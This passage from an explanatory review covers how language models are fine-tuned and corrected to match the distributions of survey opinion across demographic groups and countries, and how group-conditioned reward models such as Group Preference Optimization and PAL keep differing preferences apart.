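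Training on smaller datasets could make a model's answers less varied. The fourth model, Qwen3.5-2B, started close to the human level of variety, but early in training on the General Social Survey, its answers matched each other 2.2 times as often as people's did. Its variety later recovered. A model can also match the human level of variety without matching people's answers. For example, if a model reversed the Southerners' split, giving "very unlikely" 30% of the time and "very likely" 10%, its measured variety would still match theirs exactly.

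### The data and the starting models

SubPOP's training set has 3,229 multiple-choice questions from 53 waves, or rounds, of Pew's American Trends Panel. Suh and colleagues left out every wave that appears in OpinionQA so they could use OpinionQA as a test set. They also dropped questions that had more than ten options or depended on an earlier answer. They used GPT-4o to lightly reword the rest, since some made little sense outside the original questionnaire. A second test set has 133 questions from the 2022 General Social Survey, which NORC at the University of Chicago runs independently of Pew.

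The 22 groups each share one attribute:

- **Region:** Northeast, South
- **Education:** less than high school, college graduate or above
- **Gender:** men, women
- **Race or ethnicity:** Black, white, Asian, Hispanic
- **Income:** under $30,000, $100,000 or more
- **Party:** Democrat, Republican
- **Ideology:** liberal, moderate, conservative
- **Religion:** Protestant, Jewish, Hindu, Muslim, atheist

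Every group contributes the same number of training examples, whatever its size. In one Pew wave, women were 54.6% of respondents and Hindus 0.9%.

Suh and colleagues started from base models because earlier work had found them better at this task than chat models, and they checked this with the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B. Before training, the chat version had a distance of 0.308 on OpinionQA, far worse than the uniform baseline of 0.178, because it put nearly all its probability on a single letter. Fine-tuning reduced its distance to 0.109, close to the fine-tuned base model's 0.106. On the General Social Survey, the fine-tuned chat model was still well above the fine-tuned base model, at 0.148 compared with 0.121.

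After fine-tuning, the chat version did no better on OpinionQA than the base model. It closed a larger share of the gap, 72% against 47%, because it started much further away.

### How large is the gain?

The next table compares each model under its best prompt with the same model after fine-tuning. The last two columns are calculated from Suh and colleagues' reported distances and their sampling floors of 0.031 for OpinionQA and 0.033 for the General Social Survey.

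| Model and test | Best prompt | Fine-tuned | Reduction in distance | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpinionQA** | | | | |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 40% | 49% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 37% | 47% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 32% | 41% |
| **General Social Survey** | | | | |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.206 | 0.121 | 41% | 49% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.194 | 0.113 | 42% | 50% |
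| Mistral-7B | 0.175 | 0.115 | 34% | 42% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.160 | 0.096 | 40% | 50% |

With its best prompt, Llama-2-7B was barely better than a uniform guess on OpinionQA, so it started with almost no usable information about how the groups' answers differ from an even split. After training, its predictions were 40% closer to the human answers than a uniform guess was. Flattening overconfident predictions to even odds could not have produced this result, because it would only have matched the uniform guess.

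These percentages differ from the ones in the paper. Suh and colleagues say that fine-tuning reduced the distance on OpinionQA by 32% to 46% compared with the best baselines, and the abstract of the published version repeats "up to 46%", but their main table supports 32% to 40%. They don't explain the 46%. They may have mixed up two measures, because they also report that Llama-2-7B closed an average of 46.7% of the gap across the 22 groups. For the General Social Survey they state 39% to 42%, which is right if the comparison is always with the question-and-answer prompt described above. But Mistral-7B did better with a prompt that included five example questions with real answer shares, and compared with that prompt, fine-tuning reduced its distance by 34%.

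The table also shows that training mattered more than size. On both tests, the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama was more accurate than the 70-billion-parameter one with its best prompt. When both were fine-tuned, the larger model's advantage on OpinionQA was only 0.012. The larger model may be capable of more, because Suh and colleagues did not search for good training settings for it.

The comparison is weakest in its alternatives to fine-tuning. The prompt with example questions asked base models to write percentages in a strict data format. Base models are bad at this, and Suh and colleagues acknowledge that the format may have worsened the results. They did not test temperature scaling or a strong chat model asked to state percentages. They did test Modular Pluralism, covered in a later section, and it did worse than a uniform guess.

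Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025) reproduced the main result in *Prompts to Proxies*. They ran the fine-tuned model that SubPOP's developers released on 208 OpinionQA questions and got a distance of 0.107. They also matched that score without fine-tuning. Their method prompts a model to act as several hundred varied respondents, then uses regression to find the weights at which the combined answers best fit a group's real ones. It needs that group's answers to other questions in the same survey, which the fine-tuned model does not. Fine-tuning may therefore be unnecessary for someone who already has a group's answers to half of a survey and wants to predict the other half.

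### New topics and a new survey institute

Most of the tests use questions that were not in the training data, because a model that had only memorized answers would be of little use. Suh and colleagues searched for near-duplicates by comparing numerical representations of the questions' meaning. But new questions can still cover topics from the training data. The largest wave in OpinionQA, with 68 questions, is about gender and leadership, and so is one of the training waves.

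Distances fell on every OpinionQA wave, by very different amounts. For Llama-2-7B, the distance fell by two thirds on questions about trust in science (from 0.159 to 0.053) and by only a quarter on questions about guns (from 0.191 to 0.145). The training data included waves on scientists, climate and COVID-19, and none devoted to guns. This fits the idea that training helps most on subjects close to those it covered, but the pattern isn't consistent, since the distance on gender and leadership fell by less than a third.

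The General Social Survey is a stricter test because a different institute wrote the questions and recruited the respondents. Fine-tuning closed 42% to 50% of the gap there, about the same as on OpinionQA. This is the best evidence that the models learned something about American opinion and not just the style of Pew's questionnaires.

Wang and colleagues found much weaker transfer when they tested the released model on ten groups' answers to 16 questions from the World Values Survey in the United States. The model's top answer matched the most common human answer 44% of the time, compared with 67% on OpinionQA. Sixteen questions is a small sample, but the result shows that success on one outside survey doesn't guarantee success on another, even in the same country.

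Fine-tuning can also improve a small model on new questions but still leave it less accurate than a larger one. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that a model trained mostly on survey answers did better only on the families of surveys it had trained on, while the most capable general models were more accurate on new questions. That result comes from a single training run on undisclosed sources, so others can't fully check it. The tests of SubPOP compare each fine-tuned model with models from 2023 and 2024, so they don't show whether it would be less accurate than newer general models.

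Online polls are further still from the training data. In *MindVote*, Mao, Tao and Wang (2026) tested three released SubPOP models on polls from Reddit and Weibo and found that they did worse than general models of the same family. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and a uniform guess scores 0.70, the SubPOP version of Llama-3-70B scored 0.81 and the general version 0.84. This comparison can't establish Mao and colleagues' conclusion that training on surveys damages a model's grasp of social media, because the SubPOP models started from base models, while the general versions had been through instruction tuning. The test also asked for step-by-step reasoning and formatted output, which SubPOP training never involved.

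### Groups the model never trained on

Survey designers often care about groups that no model has been trained on. Suh and colleagues tested whether the gains extend to such groups by using age groups, since none of SubPOP's 22 groups is defined by age. The results below are for Llama-2-7B on OpinionQA.

| Age group | Sampling floor | Best prompt | Fine-tuned | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
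| 18–29 | 0.023 | 0.185 | 0.096 | 55% |
| 30–49 | 0.014 | 0.151 | 0.093 | 42% |
| 50–64 | 0.014 | 0.154 | 0.101 | 38% |
| 65 and over | 0.013 | 0.195 | 0.115 | 44% |

The average was about 45%, close to the 46.7% for groups that were in the training data. Across all 23 unseen groups, which also include Buddhists, Midwesterners and people who call themselves very liberal, the average was 43%. The weakest results were for people whose race Pew records as "other" (28%) and for Orthodox Christians (30%). Suh and colleagues suspect that "other" covers too varied a group of people for the label to be informative.

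However, the training data included answers from people in the unseen groups. A 25-year-old's answers, for example, counted toward the shares for women, Democrats or Southerners. Fine-tuning never linked ages to answers, but the model may have learned that link in pretraining.

A simpler possible explanation for gains on unseen groups is that the model learned how Americans in general answer polls. This would improve its predictions for almost any American group, even if the group named in the prompt had no effect on them.

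### Does the model use the group's name?

Wang and colleagues' results show how much a model could gain without using a group's name. On the same 16 World Values Survey questions, they fitted one set of weights for their simulated respondents to the whole US population and used it for every group. The mean squared error between predicted and actual shares was 0.0092. Fitting separate weights to each group lowered it only to 0.0090. A low average error across groups is therefore weak evidence of steerability, at least on questions where groups mostly agree.

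To test for steering, Suh and colleagues deliberately named the wrong group. They compared one group's real answers with the model's prediction when the prompt named a different group, and averaged the distance over all questions. They call this intergroup disagreement:

D(t, s) = average over questions of W(P_H(· | x, t), P_M(· | x, s))

Here *t* is the group whose real answers serve as the target, *s* is the group named in the prompt, and W is the Wasserstein distance. Suppose 70% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans answer "yes" to a question, and Democrats are the target. A model that ignores the prompt and always gives 50% is off by 0.2, whichever party the prompt names. A perfectly steered model is off by 0 when the prompt names Democrats and by 0.4 when it names Republicans. Naming the wrong group should increase a steerable model's error, and by more when the two groups differ more.

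Among six education levels, from less than high school to a postgraduate degree, people's real answers differ more the further apart two levels are. Llama-2-7B did not show this pattern before fine-tuning but did afterwards, although only two of the six levels were in the fine-tuning data. Suh and colleagues found similar patterns for age, party and ideology, and for race except for the "other" category.

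This is good evidence that fine-tuning taught the model to use the group's name, and it rules out the model having learned only the national average. It doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from steering. Suh and colleagues present the results as heat maps and describe the resemblance without a summary number. They also don't include a predictor that gives every group the national distribution, which would make it possible to split the 47% into a part that comes from knowing how Americans answer overall and a part that comes from knowing how the group's answers differ.

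The prompts also name only one attribute at a time, so Suh and colleagues leave open whether the model can predict the answers of groups defined by several attributes, such as young Black conservatives.

### Would more survey data close the rest of the gap?

Three of the models achieved 72% to 78% of their full gain when trained on a random quarter of SubPOP. The distance continued to fall as Suh and colleagues added the rest of the data, roughly following a straight line on a log-log plot. They extrapolate from this line to estimate that Mistral-7B would reach a distance of 0.07 with 25 times as much data, closing about 68% of the gap, compared with 47% now.

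The estimate is rough because it extrapolates a trend measured over a fourfold increase in data to a further 25-fold increase. The data would also be hard to find. SubPOP got about 61 usable questions from each Pew wave, and Pew runs about 20 surveys a year. At that rate, collecting 25 times as many questions would take more than 60 years. Other survey institutes could supply some of the questions. Adding more groups per question would also help if extra groups are as useful as extra questions, but nobody has shown that they are.

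Fine-tuning may not be the best use of new data for a pollster who has to pay for every answer. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2026) found that, with a fixed number of human responses, estimates were much better when most of the responses were used to correct the model's output afterwards rather than to fine-tune the model. This correction does not change the model, so it does not help a developer who wants the model itself to be pluralistic.

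### One country and largely one panel

All of SubPOP's training and test data come from the United States, and its training data come from the same Pew panel as its main test, OpinionQA. The panel surveys many of the same people repeatedly, so some of the same people answered both the training and the test questions. This could inflate scores for small groups. If the few Muslims on the panel happen to be unusual, a model could learn their peculiarities in training and score well on the test by reproducing them.

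The General Social Survey results suggest that quirks of the panel explain little of the improvement. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B closed 38% of the gap for Muslims on OpinionQA and 48% on the General Social Survey, which had different respondents. For Hindus, it closed 39% and 50%. If the model had relied on quirks of the panel, it should have done worse on the General Social Survey.

Small groups still have the largest distances after training. On OpinionQA, the fine-tuned model's distance was about 0.16 for both Muslims and Hindus and about 0.10 for white respondents. But the surveys are much noisier for small groups. The sampling floor is 0.089 for Muslims, 0.079 for Hindus and 0.012 for white respondents. The model's distance exceeds that floor by 0.070 for Muslims, 0.081 for Hindus and 0.085 for white respondents, so noise could account for the whole difference between the groups.

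## Fine-tuning across countries, and with few survey answers

SubPOP covers only one country, and its tests don't show how much of the gain depends on the group named in the prompt. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) addressed both points in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*. They fine-tuned seven open models on World Values Survey answers from 46 countries, then tested them on countries and questions not in the training data.

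Their method, first-token alignment, is close to SubPOP's and uses the same forward Kullback–Leibler loss, but the prompt names a country. It might ask how interested in politics someone from Andorra would say they are. Training then moves the model's probability for each answer towards the share of Andorran respondents who chose it: 15% very interested, 29% somewhat, 28% not very and 28% not at all. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the Kullback–Leibler loss beat three alternatives, including Wasserstein distance, on every test.

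The data cover 65 countries and 246 questions. Cao and colleagues trained on 150 questions on topics such as social values, trust, corruption and migration. They kept all 61 questions about politics for testing and used the other 35, on religious and ethical values, for validation. They also held back eight African countries and eleven medium-GDP countries from several continents (Nigeria and Morocco are in both sets). The training set includes no African country, so the African test covers a continent that is new to the fine-tuning.

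The table gives one minus the Jensen–Shannon measure, so 1 is a perfect match. Cao and colleagues call the measure a divergence, although Durmus and colleagues, whom they follow, used the distance. The last three columns show scores after fine-tuning. The averages also include the medium-GDP countries. Vicuna is a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on people's conversations with ChatGPT, and the Distil-Qwen models are Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

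| Model | Average before | Average after | New questions, known countries | Known questions, Africa | New questions, Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 0.749 | 0.808 | 0.766 | 0.859 | 0.767 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.754 | 0.819 | 0.781 | 0.869 | 0.781 |
| Llama-3-8B (base) | 0.765 | 0.812 | 0.770 | 0.858 | 0.773 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.613 | 0.823 | 0.777 | 0.881 | 0.783 |
| Distil-Qwen-7B | 0.648 | 0.801 | 0.756 | 0.781 | 0.803 |
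| Distil-Qwen-14B | 0.721 | 0.826 | 0.777 | 0.816 | 0.827 |
| Distil-Qwen-32B | 0.701 | 0.822 | 0.800 | 0.821 | 0.815 |

Cao and colleagues highlight their largest gain, which was for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its average score rose by 34.3%, and its Wasserstein distance (which they call earth mover's distance) fell from 0.136 to 0.067. But this model had the worst starting score of the seven. The base version of the same model gained only 6% and ended up almost level with it. The Instruct model scored 0.738 before fine-tuning when it was prompted to state percentages, and fine-tuning improved on that score by about 12%.

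### How much of the gain depends on the country?

Cao and colleagues repeated every test with a randomly chosen wrong country in the prompt. Fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct still scored 0.786, compared with 0.823 for the right country and 0.613 before training, so 82% of the gain remained. The model could probably keep even more of the gain if the prompt named no country, because a wrong name can mislead it.

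Fine-tuning made the models more sensitive to which country was named. Across the seven models, naming the wrong country lowered the average score by about 0.005 before training and 0.026 after it. Cao and colleagues report the second figure as a drop of 16.7%, but their table supports a drop of about 3%. The models learned to adjust their answers somewhat to the named country, but they learned much more about how people in any country tend to answer survey questions.

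Shuffling the answer options lowered the average score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.823 to 0.782. The drop was roughly three times as large on questions from the training set as on new ones, which suggests that the model had partly memorized which letters were popular. Cao and colleagues consider the effect small compared with the gain from fine-tuning, but it was about as large as the effect of changing which country was named. Shuffling the options during training would be a sensible precaution.

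### Why new questions are harder than new countries

The base version of Llama 3 shows the difference between known and new questions most clearly, because it did not start with the extreme overconfidence of the Instruct version. Fine-tuning raised its score on known questions by 0.090 in African countries and by 0.096 in medium-GDP countries. On new questions, the gain was 0.011 to 0.021, whether or not the country was new.

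A likely explanation is that the model can base its first guess for any country on other countries' answers if it has trained on the question, but has no such starting point for a new question. To predict how Kenyans answer a familiar question about trust, for example, it only needs to adjust the answers it has seen from dozens of other countries. This works well if countries overlap a great deal, and there is reason to think they do. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) cites work by Fischer and Schwartz, who argue that values vary much more within countries than between them.

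The wrong-country test supports this explanation. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored about 0.83 on known questions even with the wrong country in the prompt, but less than 0.79 on new questions with the right country.

But the new questions were also on a new topic, so the test can't show whether a new question about trust or corruption would be equally hard. The pattern is less clear for the Distil-Qwen models. In Africa, the 7B and 14B versions scored slightly higher on new questions than on known ones. But their Wasserstein distances were worse on new questions, especially in medium-GDP countries, where the 7B model's distance was 0.072 on known questions and 0.107 on new ones.

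A natural baseline for predicting a new country's answers is the average of the training countries' answers to the same question. Cao and colleagues report that this baseline scores 0.509 in Africa. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned on those same answers, scored 0.826 there even with the wrong country in the prompt, which is hard to reconcile with such a low baseline. Until someone rechecks the baseline, it is unclear how much fine-tuning improves on simple averaging.

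Fine-tuning transferred to a different survey about as well as to new questions. On Pew's Global Attitudes questions, Llama-3-8B-Instruct improved from 0.617 to 0.767 in a sample of ten training countries and from 0.613 to 0.755 in the medium-GDP countries. Its top answer matched the most common human answer 56–57% of the time, up from 45–47%.

### Learning the differences between groups

Fine-tuning a model on answers from only a few people in the target population fits it to random variation in the sample as well as to the group's opinions. In *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, Huang, Li and Shao (2025) ask why anyone would then use the model instead of simply reporting the sample. They train the model on how opinions change from one group to another, because data from many groups can give a steadier estimate of a difference than data from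 one small group can give of that group's opinions.

One of their examples comes from the European Social Survey, which asks people to rate their satisfaction with their government from 0 to 10. The prompt describes a 64-year-old German woman with the highest possible interest in politics, no trust in political parties and views slightly right of center. Very few respondents will fit that description, so their answers give a noisy estimate of what such women think.

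Distribution Shift Alignment first trains the model on each subgroup's recorded distribution of answers, much as in SubPOP. It then compares subgroups that differ in exactly one attribute. In a hypothetical example, people with no trust in parties rate the government about two points lower than otherwise similar people with moderate trust, and the gap is similar from the least satisfied respondents to the most satisfied. The method takes the model's prediction for women with moderate trust, lowers it by two points and trains the prediction for women with no trust towards the result. It estimates each shift from all the available pairs and adjusts only the smaller subgroup in a pair, where the data are less reliable.

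This assumes that an attribute has roughly the same effect whatever a person's other attributes are. The assumption would fail if, for example, more education made left-wing respondents more satisfied and right-wing respondents less so. Huang and colleagues prove that shifts can recover a group's distribution exactly when effects combine independently and the other distributions are known. They add that the proof gives no guarantee for small samples, which are the reason for using the method.

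Huang and colleagues' main experiment used 20 questions from each of five surveys from Europe, China and around the world. They drew a training sample of 1,000 to 4,000 respondents and treated the full survey as the truth. The table gives average Wasserstein distances between the subgroups' predicted and full-survey distributions. Huang and colleagues did not divide these distances by the length of the answer scale, so the figures are not comparable with those from Cao and colleagues.

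| Source of the estimate | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.808 | 0.951 |
| The sample itself | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the sample | 0.121 | 0.139 |
| Distribution Shift Alignment | 0.106 | 0.113 |

Most of the improvement over the untrained model comes from the sample itself. Ordinary fine-tuning improved little on the sample's estimate, and with Llama 3 it made the estimate slightly worse. Distribution Shift Alignment's error was 21% lower than the sample's with Qwen3-4B and 16% lower with Llama 3. Its estimate was closer to the truth than the sample's in 94% to 99% of subgroups, depending on the survey, compared with 48% to 63% for ordinary fine-tuning.

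Huang and colleagues say that the method needs 53% to 69% less human data for similar accuracy. A rough calculation suggests a smaller reduction, a little under 40%. The error of a random sample usually shrinks with the square root of its size, so cutting the error by 21% is equivalent to surveying about 1.6 times as many people. The two estimates may differ because of the sample sizes the researchers compared. This reduction applies only when some people have already answered the question, and the benefit becomes marginal once the sample is large.

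They also tested the method without any answers from the target population, on Cao and colleagues' data. With Llama 3, the Wasserstein distance fell from 0.081 to 0.064 on new questions, from 0.073 to 0.064 in new countries and from 0.087 to 0.079 when both were new. The gain was smaller in new countries, probably because differences between groups in one population may not hold in another. The comparisons for two Qwen3 models are less reliable because their listed baseline scores match, to the last digit, those that Cao and colleagues published for two Distil-Qwen models.

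### Correcting the output

A developer who can't change a model's weights can still correct the distributions it produces. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues did this with regression (*Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, 2025). If a model gives an answer 60% and 25% of survey respondents chose it, that pair becomes a training example. The regression learns a general rule for converting the model's percentages into survey percentages, applies it to each answer to a new question, and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

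They tested 15 models on 92 questions from OpinionQA, the World Values Survey and the Wellcome Global Monitor, an international survey about science and health. The correction improved the alignment score in 94.8% of settings, by 16.3% on average. The gain depended heavily on how they obtained the percentages. For the five main models, with no group named in the prompt, the average score rose from 64 to 85 out of 100 when the percentages came from repeated answers, but only from 80 to 85 when the models stated the percentages themselves.

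The gains were also uneven across groups. These are average scores for the five models' stated percentages on the Wellcome questions.

| Region | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Central Africa | 69.7 | 81.1 |
| Southern Africa | 74.4 | 85.9 |
| Central America and Mexico | 74.1 | 84.9 |
| Northern America | 84.8 | 84.8 |
| Northern Europe | 86.2 | 84.1 |
| Australia and New Zealand | 85.6 | 82.6 |

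The prompts behind these scores did not name a region, so a model's prediction for a question was essentially the same for everyone. The uncorrected predictions were closest to opinion in rich Western countries, and the correction moved them towards the average of all groups. That is a real improvement in distributional pluralism for the world as a whole, and the average score hides its cost to Australians. It adds nothing to steerability.

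On the World Values Survey, 9 of the 15 combinations of model and elicitation method had exactly the same score, 80.3, after correction by the regression, although their scores before correction ranged from 46.5 to 75.3. The simplest explanation is that the regression gave almost the same distribution whatever the model's output was.

### Detailed profiles instead of country names

The opposite approach is to describe people in more detail. In *DVMap*, Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026) replace the country name with a profile of 11 attributes, including country, age, income, education, occupation and religion. They train models on 16 World Values Survey questions in ten countries. The model writes out how the attributes might affect the answer, weighs the options and chooses one. Reinforcement learning rewards it if the choice matches the respondent's.

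This method is designed for steerable pluralism and does not represent disagreement among people with the same profile. If such people answer a question differently, Zhu and colleagues remove that combination of profile and question from the data. They describe the remaining data as high-consensus, but only about a third of the samples share a profile with another sample, so the consensus for the rest is one person's answer.

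The resulting version of Qwen3-8B predicted 48.6% of answers correctly for new profiles, about the same as GPT-4o (48.5%), which is a much larger model. The results for Llama-3.2-3B show how far the training generalizes:

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| New profiles | 36.2% | 49.0% |
| New countries | 36.9% | 48.4% |
| New questions | 34.3% | 36.3% |

New questions were again much harder than new countries, even though the training method and the measure of success were different. Accuracy didn't always improve, even when a new question closely resembled a training question. In an analysis of seven new questions, accuracy rose by 13 points on confidence in the courts, which resembles a training question about the police, but fell by 6 points on trust in strangers, which resembles one about trust in people one knows. People who trust their neighbors don't necessarily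 trust strangers, so a model that predicts the same answer to both questions will be wrong about many of them.

An independent test of this kind of transfer is planned for November 2026. PlurVA-LLM's *The First Workshop on Pluralistic Value Alignment of LLMs* (2026) will include a contest on value judgments in China, Indonesia and Sri Lanka. One track will test whether a model aligned with one value system can adapt to another.

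### When a few real answers are better

For a single country, a small random sample of real answers can be as accurate as a model trained on other countries. On known questions in Africa, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a Wasserstein distance of 0.060 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a question has four equally popular answers, a random sample of about 37 people would be equally accurate on average. On new questions in Africa, the model's distance was 0.080, which a sample of about 21 people would match. These are rough calculations for an ideal random sample, which is often expensive to recruit. But the same 37 people can answer a whole questionnaire, and their answers are just as accurate on new topics.

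The case for using a model is stronger when there are many groups. Surveying forty people in each of 200 subgroups would take 8,000 interviews, and some subgroups would be very hard to reach. Huang and colleagues' findings suggest that the best option then is to survey as many people as possible and use a model to smooth the survey results.

Kambhatla and colleagues found that between one and ten complete distributions from an existing survey were usually enough to train their correction. But each distribution is a group's full set of answer shares for one question, so it may summarize hundreds of interviews. With only five distributions, the corrected scores for the worst-affected groups were up to 2.4 points lower than with the full training set.

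Someone who mainly wants an accurate estimate should hold back some human answers from training and use them to correct the model's remaining bias, as Krsteski and colleagues' experiments also suggest. *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify* (2025) derives a rule for dividing a fixed number of human answers between training and correction, and tests the approach on wine reviews.

A developer who wants the model itself to be pluralistic has to train it on survey answers. The results from Cao and colleagues and from Zhu and colleagues both suggest spending money on a wider range of questions before adding more countries, because models generalize much more easily to a new country than to a new topic.

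## Training reward models that keep groups apart

Training on survey answers requires a relevant survey, and few surveys cover questions such as how a chatbot should comfort someone who is grieving. For free text, developers rely on judges' choices between two responses to the same prompt. An ordinary reward model learns from these choices to give each response one score for everybody, whereas a group-conditioned reward model gives a score that depends on the judge's group or inferred type.

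### The Bradley–Terry model and what pooling does

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. If responses A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, the probability that a judge prefers A is

P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The probability of choosing A depends only on the gap between the two rewards. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance of choosing A, a gap of 1 in A's favor means 73%, and a gap of 2.2 means 90%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the judges' recorded choices as probable as possible.

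Suppose 60% of the judges belong to a group that prefers A with probability 0.9, and the other 40% belong to a group that prefers B with probability 0.9. A judge picked at random prefers A with probability

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

The reward gap that gives 0.58 is ln(0.58/0.42), or 0.32, whereas the groups' own gaps are +2.20 and −2.20. The pooled reward model therefore represents a slight preference for A that nobody in the population has.

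The pooled model correctly estimates the overall share choosing A at 58%, but it mispredicts many individual judges' choices. If it predicts A every time, it is correct for 58% of choices, while a model given each judge's group is correct for 90%.

The pooled share also can't reveal that the groups exist. If each judge compared the pair only once, the data would look the same if every judge preferred A with probability 0.58. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a general limit: one comparison per judge can't distinguish an indifferent population from one that is evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Two comparisons per judge can be enough, under some assumptions about how preferences are structured. If the judges in the example compared A and B twice, and their answers varied independently as the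 formula assumes, the two answers would match 82% of the time, compared with 51% if every judge preferred A with probability 0.58. To use this information, a developer has to know which answers came from the same person.

When there are more than two responses, pooling can also give the highest reward to one that neither group likes best. With unlimited data and a free choice of score for each response, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda score, which is the probability that a random judge prefers the response to a random rival. Suppose each group prefers its own favorite to a third response, C, with probability 0.60, and prefers C to the other group's favorite with probability 0.86. C then beats a random rival 63% of the time, compared with 50% for A and 37% for B, so it gets the highest reward.

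That may be reasonable if everyone has to share one answer. But a model trained to maximize this reward will tend to give both groups the compromise, and later training can turn even a small reward gap into a large difference in how often the model gives each response.

### What a developer must know about the judges

Several designs avoid this averaging. They need different information about the people judging, and researchers have tested them in different ways.

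| Design | Information needed | What the tests measure |
|---|---|---|
| Group Preference Optimization | A few of the group's answers | Match with the group's answer shares |
| PAL | Several comparisons by the same judge | Accuracy in predicting choices |
| Variational preference learning | Several comparisons by the same judge | Accuracy in predicting choices |
| Distributional preference learning | Nothing about individual judges | Accuracy in predicting choices |
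| Pairwise calibrated rewards | Several judges per comparison, who can be anonymous | Match with the share of judges who prefer each response |

Only the first and last designs have been measured against distributions. Predicting choices more accurately helps with steering, because a developer has to know what a group prefers before training a model to provide it. But more accurate prediction is not evidence that any model gives answers in the right proportions.

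### A known group with a few example answers

The simplest way to keep groups apart is to train a separate reward model for each one. *Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) tried this with 15 or 20 examples per group, and it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples, possibly because the reward models overfitted. The paper's own method shares what it learns across groups. It adds a small separate network to a language model without changing the model's weights.

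The language model first turns each question and answer option into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. The small network then trains on survey data as follows:

1. Pick a training group at random, such as Hindus or people earning under $30,000.
2. Split the group's survey questions at random into context questions and target questions.
3. Give the network the context questions with the group's answer shares, and the target questions with the shares blanked out.
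4. Adjust the network so that its predictions for the target questions move towards the group's real shares.

Repeating this over many groups is a form of meta-learning: the network learns how to infer a group's opinions from examples of its answers. When a new group comes along, the developer supplies some of its answers as context and does no further training. The quantity that training maximizes is

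L(θ) = E_{g,m} [ Σ_{i=m+1}^{n} log p_θ(y_i | x_1…x_n, y_1…y_m) ]

Here *x* is the embedding of a question and answer option, *y* is the share of group *g* that chose the option, and the first *m* of the *n* examples are the context.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on 22 US groups in OpinionQA, using the 500 contentious questions, and on 14 countries in GlobalOpinionQA. They trained on 40%, 60% or 80% of the groups and tested on the rest, with two language models from 2023, Alpaca-7B and Llama-2-13B-chat. The method's alignment scores were 7.1% higher than the best alternative's on OpinionQA and 8.4% higher on GlobalOpinionQA. On OpinionQA, the best alternative was fine-tuning the language model itself to learn from example answers, and this took about 4.7 times as long as training with their method.

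With Alpaca-7B, the score on OpinionQA rose from 0.920 to 0.946 when the share of groups used in training increased from 40% to 80%. A score of 0.946 means a Wasserstein distance of 0.054, about half the 0.094 to 0.106 that Suh and colleagues' fine-tuned models achieved. These distances aren't directly comparable, because Suh and colleagues kept the test questions out of training. Zhao and colleagues held out groups and don't mention holding out questions, so their network had apparently seen other groups' answers to the test questions. As the cross-country results showed, predicting a new group's answers to a familiar question is much easier than predicting answers to a new question.

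Zhao and colleagues also don't compare the network's predictions with the average of the training groups' answers, so readers can't tell how much it learned about differences between groups. They chart individual questions on which its predictions changed from group to group, which is encouraging but doesn't measure how much it learned.

The network doesn't need a group's name. Adding a description of the group lowered the best OpinionQA score from 0.946 to 0.926, perhaps because such a small network lacks the world knowledge to make words like "Hindu" or "Northeast" informative. A group can therefore be any set of people who have answered some questions, or even one person. In a test on 100 respondents from each of 15 polls, the network used 40% of each person's 30 answers to predict the other 60%, and was more accurate than the alternatives.

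These gains are in how well the added network matches distributions. The language model's answers stay the same until someone uses the network's scores to select among the model's responses or to train the model. Zhao and colleagues describe how to do this for free text, for example by sampling several responses and keeping the one the network scores highest for the group, but they leave testing to future work.

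### An inferred type of person

Preference datasets often have no demographic labels, and people who share a label can disagree sharply. An alternative to using these labels is to infer what kind of judge someone is from their choices.

Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, do this with the ideal point model, which comes from psychology. It treats every response as a point in space and assumes that each person has an ideal point and prefers whichever response is closer to it. In PAL, everyone's ideal point is a weighted average of a few shared prototypes:

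a_i = Σ_k w_ik · p_k

P_i(A ≻ B) = h( ‖f(B) − f(a_i)‖² − ‖f(A) − f(a_i)‖² )

Here p_k is a prototype, w_ik is judge *i*'s weight on it, *f* is a learned function that places prompts and responses in the space, and *h* turns the difference in squared distances into a probability. Each judge's weights are nonnegative and add up to one.

For example, suppose judges care only about how detailed a response is, on a scale from 0 to 4, with one prototype at 0 and the other at 4. A judge with weights of 0.25 and 0.75 has an ideal point of 3. If response A is at 2.5 and B is at 1.5, their squared distances from 3 are 0.25 and 2.25. The difference is 2, which the Bradley–Terry curve converts to an 88% chance of choosing A. A judge with the weights reversed has an ideal point of 1 and a 12% chance of choosing A.

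This design needs very little data from a new judge. The prototypes and the function *f* stay fixed, so the system only has to learn the judge's weights, which reduce to a single number when there are two prototypes. In a second version, the ideal point also depends on the prompt, so a judge can prefer brevity for one kind of request and detail for another.

Chen and colleagues used human choices between summaries and between generated images, plus a partly synthetic dataset built from Anthropic's personas. They report that a small network on top of a large model's embeddings roughly matched much larger reward models in accuracy. For the two human datasets, the gain is mainly in efficiency. They argue that current preference datasets contain little genuine disagreement because the people collecting them gave all the judges the same strict rubric.

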